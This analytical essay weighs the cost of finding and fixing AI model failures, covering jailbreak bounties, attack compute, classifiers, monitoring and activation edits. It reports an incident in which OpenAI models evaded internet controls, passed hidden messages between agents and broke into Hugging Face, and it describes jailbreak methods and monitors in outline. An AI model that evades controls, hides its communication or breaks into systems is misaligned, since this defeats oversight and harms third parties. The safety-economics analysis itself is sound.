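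Anthropic's testers evidently didn't all calculate like this, since they earned an average of $15 to $20 an hour. Some probably took part for the reputation or the fun, and others may have overrated their chances. At $100 an hour, the 4,720 hours of the first exercise would have cost $472,000, about five times what Anthropic paid. Payouts can therefore understate how much effort went into the testing, and a prize that goes unclaimed can make a model look stronger than it is.

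How long a prize goes unclaimed also depends on the terms of the test, including how hard its questions are. In the first exercise, more than 30 reports answered the easiest question but only four answered the hardest. A lab could probably keep its prize unclaimed for much longer by choosing ten questions as hard as that one, without improving the model.

Hours of effort are more informative than prices. If testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average of one every T hours, the chance of finding none in H hours is e^(−H/T), which is below 5% when T is less than about a third of H. Testers found none in 4,720 hours on the prototype, which suggests that a universal jailbreak of it would take at least 1,570 hours on average. The public challenge's one success in 3,700 hours is compatible with that, so the different outcomes don't show that the second system was weaker.

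Anthropic reports that 1,700 hours of red teaming on its newer classifiers, comprising 198,000 attempts, found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. By the same method, that supports a minimum of only about 570 hours per universal jailbreak. The newer system may well be much stronger, but the search was too short to show that with this method. All these figures count an expert's hour the same as a beginner's, which is clearly wrong, so they are useful mainly for checking how much an unsuccessful search can prove.

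Raising a price until someone accepts also gives testers a reason to delay reporting what they have found. OpenAI dealt with this when it increased the rewards for flaws in its software in November 2026. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, it applied the new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topped up rewards from the previous 30 days where the new rates were higher, so researchers who had recently reported a flaw didn't lose out.

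### Software flaws fetch more

OpenAI's software bounty started in April 2023 with rewards of up to $20,000 (Pringle, 2023). Since November 2026, OpenAI has offered a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT. It offers up to $100,000 for exceptional flaws, or up to $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI will pay more than three times as much for the worst software flaws as for a universal biology jailbreak.

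A company sets its reward partly by what it would lose, so that ratio doesn't mean that software is three times as hard to break. OpenAI would quickly lose business if customer data were stolen, whereas much of the harm from a biological weapon would fall on people who have never used ChatGPT. A profit-minded lab would therefore tend to offer less for jailbreaks than finding them is worth to the public.

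Competition between buyers raises prices further. Brokers buy software exploits, which are working methods of attack, and resell them mainly to governments. In 2024 one broker, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to take over an iPhone without any action by its owner. Apple raised its top reward to $2 million in 2025, before bonuses. These prices reflect how much spy agencies want to get into phones as well as how hard the flaws are to find. Jailbreaks don't seem to have a comparable open market. If a lab is the only lawful buyer willing to pay much for them, its offer mostly shows what it chose to spend.

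### The work after a report arrives

Someone has to read every report, including the worthless ones. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them AI-written. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote that the bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, but that by 2025 fewer than one report in 20 described a real vulnerability. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours.

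Even if three people spent half an hour each on a report, curl would have spent 30 hours sorting the 20 reports it received for every real vulnerability. At $100 an hour, that time would have cost $3,000, compared with an average reward of about $1,150. This cost never appeared in the bounty's accounts because most people who work on curl are volunteers.

Companies try to make the people who submit reports do more of the sorting. Anthropic's public bounty requires a working demonstration and lets staff close unproven reports from AI or automated scanners. It pays only the first person to report a flaw, and only once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. OpenAI instead pays extra for high-quality reports, because a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. Under both approaches, each report takes more work to produce, so the same prize attracts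 less effort to find flaws.

Labs can sort jailbreak reports more cheaply by having a model grade them, as Anthropic did. In the public challenge, the grader refused to judge about 1% of all submissions and 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic later concluded that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of all results. That error rate is low, but the first exercise showed that testers will also learn to tailor their submissions to the grader.

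Better reports don't remove the bottleneck. Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes a running count of what happens to them. These flaws are in other people's code, not in a model, but the count shows the effect of making flaws easy to find. The figures cover the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
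| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, whereas curl's maintainers were confirming less than 5% of theirs. But five-sixths of the candidates were still waiting for review, which Anthropic describes as the step that limits the process. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check, so maintainers had to do some of the sorting. About 12% of the reported flaws had a patch. That share should rise because patches take time, but for now Anthropic's models are finding flaws much faster than people can fix them.

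The security firm Alt Security also ran into the same delay when it looked for flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that five flaws the firm identified publicly now have fixes, but many of the dozens it reported privately don't.

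Delay is becoming more dangerous because someone else with a good model may soon find the same flaw. Anthropic will therefore cut its disclosure deadline for serious bugs to 30 days in 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling AI-found flaws lets maintainers decide who learns of them first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

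The public bounty rules set no such deadline for fixing a jailbreak. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, describes a researcher's complaint that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about its models' failures. In July, the researcher and collaborators at SEI CERT, a US centre for computer security, had described several ways around Claude's safeguards, and one of them reportedly still worked in December. If the complaint is accurate, Anthropic learned of that jailbreak without paying for it and still hadn't fixed it five months later.

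## How quickly do returns to searching for failures fall?

Common failures turn up first, so later ones take more compute to find. If testers keep using the same method, each new failure can take several times as much compute to find as the last. A stronger attacker or a new kind of attack can make failures easy to find again, so a long search that finds nothing may show only that the method has found all the failures it can.

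### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of queries, and the queries are independent. When p is small, the chance that n queries produce no failure is about e^(−pn), the same formula as for hours of unsuccessful bounty testing. It falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure a lab needs this many queries:

n ≈ 3/p

| Failure rate | Queries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Failures per day at 1 billion queries a day |
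| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 |

Safety test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts. Finding no failures on 1,000 prompts rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, and a rate below that could still mean millions of failures a day in a popular product. Testing a thousand rewordings of one request reveals even less, because the prompts are not independent.

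Checking the answers adds to the work. At a failure rate of one in a million, 3 million queries produce three failures on average. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will also raise about 300 false alarms, and an expert will have to read about a hundred of them for every real failure.

Red teaming reduces the number of queries needed by choosing ones that are more likely to cause failures. If an attacker's prompts work once in 1,000 tries instead of once in a million, 3,000 queries are enough.

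### Forecasting failures from a small sample

A lab can also get more information from each query by measuring how close it came to causing a failure, rather than just whether it did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this using a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is giving one specific answer, a lab can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the model to produce the answer.

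They found that the highest elicitation probability in a batch of queries tends to rise predictably as the batch grows:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The lab estimates the constants c and k from its ten highest-scoring test queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict rare events such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

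For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10^(−6) chance of producing a forbidden answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^(−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a 0.2% chance, the worst in 100,000 a 1.7% chance and the worst in a million a 6.5% chance. The lab could forecast these chances from 1,000 queries even if none of them had produced the answer.

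Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries.

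In another test, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

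The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when something fails. A small sample may also miss the kind of query that causes the worst failures. If one user in 50,000 writes in an unusual dialect that gets past the model's training, a trend fitted to 1,000 ordinary queries won't reveal it. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but testing this would have been too expensive.

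### Why the number of queries misleads

Most tests report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of queries, even though one attack can use far more compute per query than another. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) plots success against compute instead. Its *risk-compute curves* show the share of forbidden requests on which an attack succeeds within a given amount of compute per request. The paper measures compute in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens.

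This table compares the compute that three known attacks needed to succeed on half of the requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, within ten queries per request. The attack that uses the least compute puts the request in a ready-made template. The second uses another model to rewrite the request after each refusal. The third, gradient search, uses the target model's internal calculations to look for text that makes it comply, and runs the target on 128 candidates at every step.

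| Target model | Templates (trillion operations) | Rewriting (trillion operations) | Gradient search (trillion operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3, before post-training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | 52.4 | Never reached half | Never reached half |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Tulu 3, after final reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |
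| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.8 | 38.9 | 399.7 |

On the final version of Tulu 3, templates worked on 90% of requests within ten queries, while gradient search worked on 54%. The difference in compute was larger, because templates needed only about a twentieth as much as gradient search to succeed on half of the requests. A red team with a fixed budget would learn much more by trying templates first.

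Tulu 3 got easier to break as post-training went on. Templates worked on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third, so tests of an early version can be out of date by release. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later stages reward useful answers in ways that can make the model refuse less often.

Gradient search needed 20 times as much compute to reach the halfway mark on the larger Qwen model as on the smaller one. Most of that increase comes from running a bigger model, not from needing many more steps, because the larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters and each step of the attack takes roughly 15 times as much compute. Gradient search also succeeded less often on the larger model, on 73% of requests instead of 99%. Model size made little difference against templates, which still worked on 94% of requests.

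The compute needed also depended on the type of harm. In a version of Qwen3 trained specifically for safety, reaching the halfway mark took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime. Safety training had made the model easier to exploit per unit of compute for cybercrime and other illegal activities, which an average across all harms would have hidden.

More compute doesn't always help the attacker. When Ehghaghi and colleagues ran gradient search on a small model and tried the resulting prompts on a larger one, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at 15%.

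Their models have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and none of the attacks was designed for a particular defence. The totals also leave out the human work of inventing the templates, so they understate the effort template attacks required from their inventors.

### Stronger attackers find more

The returns also depend on how capable the attacker is compared with the target. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of models, in which one model tried to jailbreak the other as a human red teamer would. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored highly on the social science questions in a general knowledge test also did better, which suggests that understanding people helps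 with jailbreaks that rely on persuasion.

If this trend holds, a lab that keeps using the same attack model will find fewer failures in each new release even if the releases are no safer. The same could happen with human testers, whose abilities change slowly. A lab can avoid part of the problem by using its newest model as the attacker. A later section describes how OpenAI compared its trained attacker, GPT-Red, with human testers.

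For the same budget, though, a weaker attacker sometimes produces a more effective attack. Jones and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet as attack generators for a red team, assuming that each Sonnet query cost 10 to 100 times as much. In one case Sonnet's attacks were better and improved faster with more queries, but ten times as many Haiku queries still produced the more effective attack. Forecasts from small samples picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. The forecasts were right 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100. A lab could therefore run a small trial of each attacker before committing its budget, but the trial probably won't reliably identify the better one when their results are close.

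### How long experts need

The best public figures on human effort come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. The report says the institute's testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. For one model, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique for getting help with biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the testers needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new technique.

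That is a fortyfold increase, but it compares only two models in one of the most heavily defended areas. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports almost as much variation among recent models in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours.

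The institute attributes these differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. Using attacks collected in Gray Swan's contest, it found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. This suggests that a more capable model isn't automatically better at resisting attacks by people, which doesn't contradict Panfilov and colleagues, who studied attacks by other models.

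In more recent tests, the time needed to find a jailbreak hasn't clearly risen since the seven-hour test. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyber attacks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, says that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones. Cyber requests may be harder to defend against than biological ones because much legitimate security work looks like an attack, so these times aren't directly comparable with the earlier seven hours.

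The hours the institute spent are also a poor estimate of how long an outsider would need. To test its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes, access to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, and models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some defences so that testers could attack the others separately. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge had no such access, and many were probably much less skilled. They found one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work.

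### Comparing the cost of people and machines

Few sources report the cost of finding and confirming a failure, but some of the figures allow rough estimates. The table uses assumed prices of $2 per GPU-hour and $100 per hour of expert time. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour to run templates on 200 requests, and 3 to 10 GPU-hours for gradient search.

| Search | What it found | Rough cost of each |
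| --- | --- | --- |
| Templates on the final Tulu 3 (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | A forbidden answer | 1 cent |
| Gradient search on the final Tulu 3 (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | A forbidden answer | 6 to 19 cents |
| Gray Swan's contest | A rule broken by an AI agent | Under $3 in prizes |
| Expert, 10 minutes (UK AI Security Institute) | A universal jailbreak | $17 |
| Expert, 7 hours (UK AI Security Institute) | A universal jailbreak of a better-defended model | $700 |
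| Anthropic's public challenge | A universal jailbreak, plus three other winning entries | $55,000 in rewards for all four |

The automated attacks appear to cost almost nothing, but they repeat known techniques on a small model, and another model graded the results. Having an expert spend five minutes confirming each forbidden answer would add about $8 per answer, hundreds of times the cost of finding it with a template. For common failures, the cost of checking matters much more than the cost of attacking, so a lab would do better to confirm a sample than to read every result.

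One skilled person can be more useful than millions of routine queries for finding a new universal jailbreak of a well-defended model. That advantage may not last, because the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems.

The cost of finding failures also varies widely between models. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI did not succeed with Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers of the first two would still have got good value from a few hundred dollars of searching.

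### Does finding flaws use them up?

Software engineers have argued for two decades about whether finding flaws leaves noticeably fewer for attackers. The security researcher Eric Rescorla found little evidence that it does in his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He looked at how often people reported vulnerabilities in particular versions of four operating systems. If undiscovered flaws were running out, reports should have become rarer as each version aged, but he found no statistically reliable decline. There might be so many flaws that removing a few dozen makes no difference.

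Rescorla thought this undermined the case for disclosing flaws. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw and exploit it on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. If nobody had disclosed the flaw, attackers might never have found it. On his assumptions, disclosure reduces the expected harm only if

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

where p is the chance that attackers would otherwise find the flaw themselves, C_private is the harm they would do while only they knew of it, and C_public is the harm done after it becomes public. If secret attacks would do a quarter as much harm as public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only if p exceeds 80%. With a huge stock of flaws, p for any one of them could be far lower.

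Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, replied in 2006 with better data on one system, OpenBSD, whose developers put security first. They traced each vulnerability back to the version that introduced it. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Their statistical model estimated that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end, so the number left did seem to be shrinking, though slowly. Half of the old flaws that people found took at least 2.6 years to turn up.

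Ozment and Schechter had no record of how hard people were looking for flaws, so a decline in reports could mean that OpenBSD had fewer left or that researchers had moved on to something else. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a longer study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. It also found that both became more secure with age, although newer code wasn't necessarily better than older code.

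Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, directly measured the effort needed to find bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it crash. Across almost 300 programs, doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs again, but finding each additional new bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines. In their example, a company stops finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million and finds five more. After the company fixes those, an attacker using the same method would need about 250 million machines to find another five in the same time.

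Suppose bugs are spread evenly across the scale of rarity, with five that each turn up about once in 1,000 inputs, five once in 10,000, five once in 100,000, and so on. A search of n inputs finds most of the bugs more common than 1 in n, so every tenfold increase in n adds about five. The number of new bugs per input falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the millionth input is about 1,000 times less likely to reveal a new bug than the thousandth.

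But a search that is no longer worthwhile with one tool may become worthwhile again with another. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that the number of bugs is finite but that each more capable AI model exposes some that earlier tools couldn't reach. AISLE is a security company and has an interest in people believing this, but a bug found in OpenBSD provides some support. ai × security's *OpenBSD ftpd* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes using an OpenAI coding model to find the bug, which was 29 years old. A bug that old would have been in the code before Ozment and Schechter's study began, and would have been missed during decades of searching by people who cared about security.

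### Which findings carry over to models

Böhme and Falk's result probably applies to any automated attack that keeps drawing prompts from the same source. The first thousand prompts trigger the easy failures, and the next thousand mostly trigger the same ones. Retesting known failures after a repair should therefore take little compute compared with finding new ones. A lab that has searched thoroughly has also made it much harder for attackers to find new failures with the same method, though not with a different one.

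Ozment and Schechter's finding is harder to apply to AI models. OpenBSD's stock of old flaws could shrink because at least 61% of the final version's code had stayed the same for 7.5 years. Labs replace their models every few months, and the Tulu 3 results show that further training can bring back failures that an earlier stage suppressed. Some jailbreaks carry over from one model to the next, so the work of finding them isn't wasted, but a lab can't count on each release having fewer failures than the last.

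Rescorla's objection to disclosure is weaker for models that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can repair the model for every user at once and doesn't have to publish the jailbreak. C_public can then be close to zero. His objection is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't repair copies people already have, and a published jailbreak will keep working on them.

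A software patch also usually removes a flaw completely, whereas retraining a model may only make a failure rarer. If a repair cuts a failure's rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the lab needs 3 million queries instead of 3,000 to have a good chance of seeing it again. An attacker using the same prompts faces the same increase, so the repair is still useful. A repair reduces future searching more if it stops a whole family of jailbreaks rather than just one, and this difference matters a great deal when calculating how to split a budget between finding and fixing failures.

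## What does a fix cost, once and on every query?

A lab pays for some fixes once and for others every time someone uses the model. Retraining takes computing power before release and none afterwards, while a classifier that screens conversations adds a little to every query. Fixes can also make a model less useful by blocking harmless requests, or delay its release. The full cost is therefore

total cost = one-off cost + (cost per query × number of queries) + value of lost usefulness

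| Repair | One-off cost | Cost per query | Usefulness lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Further training | Examples, GPU-hours, retesting | None | Unrelated behaviour may change |
| Safeguard classifier | Writing examples and training the classifier | About 1% to 24% overhead | Some harmless requests blocked |
| Runtime monitoring | Building the monitors | About 20% of the compute it covers, plus staff time | Work stops while staff check an alert |
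| Narrower permissions | Engineering, and moving existing work | Very little | Tasks that need the removed access |
| Edits to internal activations | Finding and tuning the edit | Very little | Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones |

### Further training

Training a model on a modest number of examples of a failure is cheap. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 100-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each takes 6 × 10^19 operations. On chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is about 42 GPU-hours, or $84 at the $2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier. Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate many answers to each example.

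Testing the fix can take more compute than making it. To check that the failure rate had fallen below one in a million, the lab would need about 3 million queries. At 1,000 tokens each, these would take at least ten times as much compute as the training.

Retraining can also change behaviour the lab wanted to keep, and new jailbreaks may get around the repair. Some of the expert work may get cheaper. Anthropic reports that Claude, working autonomously, trained models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure without making them less capable.

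### Safeguard classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. Claude uses the list to write example prompts and answers, which Anthropic then varies by translating and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new kind of jailbreak appears, Anthropic can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

Anthropic tested the first generation of classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts and found that they cut the share that worked from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers added 23.7% overhead and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000. The increase in refusals was too small to be statistically significant.

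Cunningham and colleagues developed the second generation, which uses much less compute, in three steps. They counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Compute relative to the first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Customer traffic refused |
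| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

A classifier that read both sides of the conversation halved the rate of vulnerabilities but used 50% more compute. Cunningham and colleagues then put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on only about 10% of traffic but used about 77% of the system's compute because it screened everything. The final version replaces the smaller classifier with a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion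 for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Some of the saving came from ordinary engineering. An updated version of the larger classifier cut its cost threefold by itself.

The advertised overhead of about 1% also depends on which model the classifiers protect. Anthropic calculated it for Claude Opus 4. If another model cost a fifth as much to run, the same classifiers would add about 5%.

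Anthropic says the new system refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original (0.05% versus 0.38%). But the rebuilt first generation refused only 0.073% of customer traffic, so most of the improvement probably came from recalibrating the classifiers rather than from the new design.

The gain in security is uncertain too. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in over 1,700 hours, but they would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one in that time even if the final system were only as strong as the version before it. The evidence that the final system uses much less compute is far stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break.

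Classifiers can reduce the harm even from jailbreaks that get past them, because disguising a request and its answer makes the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such disguises on a test of advanced science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A cleverer disguise might lower the score less, so a lab can't rely on this effect.

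### Runtime monitoring

Anthropic's classifiers check conversations for forbidden subjects. Monitoring an AI agent is harder because a series of individually ordinary actions can add up to a break-in.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after an incident in July 2026. During an internal hacking test, its models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but OpenAI hadn't applied the same level of protection to these tests.

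OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators search the agent's actions and reasoning for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

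OpenAI estimates that its new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the workloads it monitors, though the amount varies a lot between them. If monitored work made up a tenth of a lab's compute, the monitoring would add 2% to the total. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*).

The incident also led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tested and strengthened its systems. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

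OpenAI hasn't said how much the delay cost. If the paused runs would have used 5% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, leaving those chips idle for two weeks would have wasted about $96 million. OpenAI could have reduced that loss by using the chips for other work, but a later release could also mean lost revenue. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute for investigating the incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million, so the delay may have cost much more than the investigation.

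### Narrower permissions

A lab can also remove an agent's access to whatever it might misuse. If an agent has no permission to delete files, no wording of a request will make it delete them, unless the restriction has a flaw.

OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for jobs that run model-written code, and has restricted internet access and standing privileges. It says that meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, many jobs still had to be moved to the new environments. After the move, the restrictions should take little extra compute, but an agent without internet access can't look up documentation or download software packages.

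OpenAI had first tried a narrower fix, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its agents had been using Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software packages, to leave each other messages and reach the internet. After Artifactory crashed on 4 July, the security team blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed the tests. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to exchange messages and get online, and they broke into Hugging Face over the following days.

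Another OpenAI team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July repair didn't know the message board existed. OpenAI had already found much of the problem but fixed only part of it.

### Direct edits to a model's activations

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers can identify a pattern of activations associated with refusal and strengthen it as the model runs, without changing the weights. This takes little compute, so it seems attractive for fixing a single jailbreak.

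In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured the damage such edits do. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given useful help with a harmful request, then tested four editing methods on four of the models. For each failure, they checked whether the edited model refused the original request and 19 harmful variations of it, and whether it still answered ten harmless prompts with the same structure or some of the same words.

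These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the change on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Similar harmless prompts not refused | Change on MMLU (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AST: edits every prompt | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST: edits prompts that match a pattern | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
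| AdaSteer: adjusts the edit to how harmful a prompt seems | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AlphaSteer: constrains the edit to spare harmless prompts | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |

CAST barely changed the MMLU score, but the model began refusing about a quarter of the similar harmless prompts. A lab that tested only general knowledge would have missed these refusals. With AlphaSteer, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model still answered 94.8% of the harmless prompts, but its MMLU score fell by 10.2 points.

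Canesse and colleagues chose harmless prompts that were close to the harmful ones, so an edit would affect a much smaller share of ordinary traffic than of these prompts. Their figures therefore can't be compared with the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's classifiers. But a chemistry teacher or a security engineer might send harmless prompts like these every day, and an average across all users would hide how badly the fix affected them.

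### When does an overhead cost more than retraining?

Suppose a lab uses 10 million GPU-hours a month to serve customers and can fix a failure either by adding a classifier with a 1% overhead or by retraining the model once. Assume that the two fixes work equally well and that traffic stays constant. The classifier uses 100,000 GPU-hours a month, or 1.2 million after a year. Retraining is cheaper over the year if it takes less than 1.2 million GPU-hours, which would cost $2.4 million at $2 each. In general,

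months to break even = one-off training cost ÷ (overhead × monthly compute)

| Overhead | GPU-hours per month | After 4 months | After 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1.2 million |
| 5% | 500,000 | 2 million | 6 million |
| 20% | 2 million | 8 million | 24 million |
| 23.7% | 2.37 million | 9.48 million | 28.4 million |

If traffic grew by 10% a month, a 1% overhead would add up to 1.2 million GPU-hours after about eight months instead of twelve. More frequent model releases also favour the classifier. If the lab replaced its model every four months and had to repeat the training each time, retraining would use less compute than the classifier only if it took under 400,000 GPU-hours per model. The classifier isn't entirely reusable either, because a probe reads one model's activations and the lab would have to train a new probe for the next model.

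Refusals can cost as much as compute. If the 10 million GPU-hours served 10 billion exchanges, a 0.05% refusal rate would block 5 million exchanges. At a loss of 4 cents each, these refusals would cost $200,000, as much as the 1% overhead costs in a month.

The small training run described earlier would take about 460 GPU-hours, including the tests. A classifier with a 1% overhead would use that much in a little over three hours. Labs still use classifiers because the two fixes don't work equally well. In Anthropic's first test, 86% of the jailbreak prompts worked on a model that had already been through safety training. A much larger training run might work better, but it could use as much compute as years of screening.

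### Software patches that fail

Software engineers have better evidence than AI labs on how often repairs fail, because they can rerun the original attack on the repaired program and then try other attacks. Two studies from October 2026 used AI agents to run such tests.

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had agents attack and repair five programs in repeated rounds. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the code.

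The rounds weren't independent, so this doesn't mean that 98% of patches fail. The agents' sessions and the state of the code carried over from one round to the next, so a defender that misunderstood a flaw at the start could lose many rounds because of the same mistake. One program also accounted for 49 of the 117 rounds.

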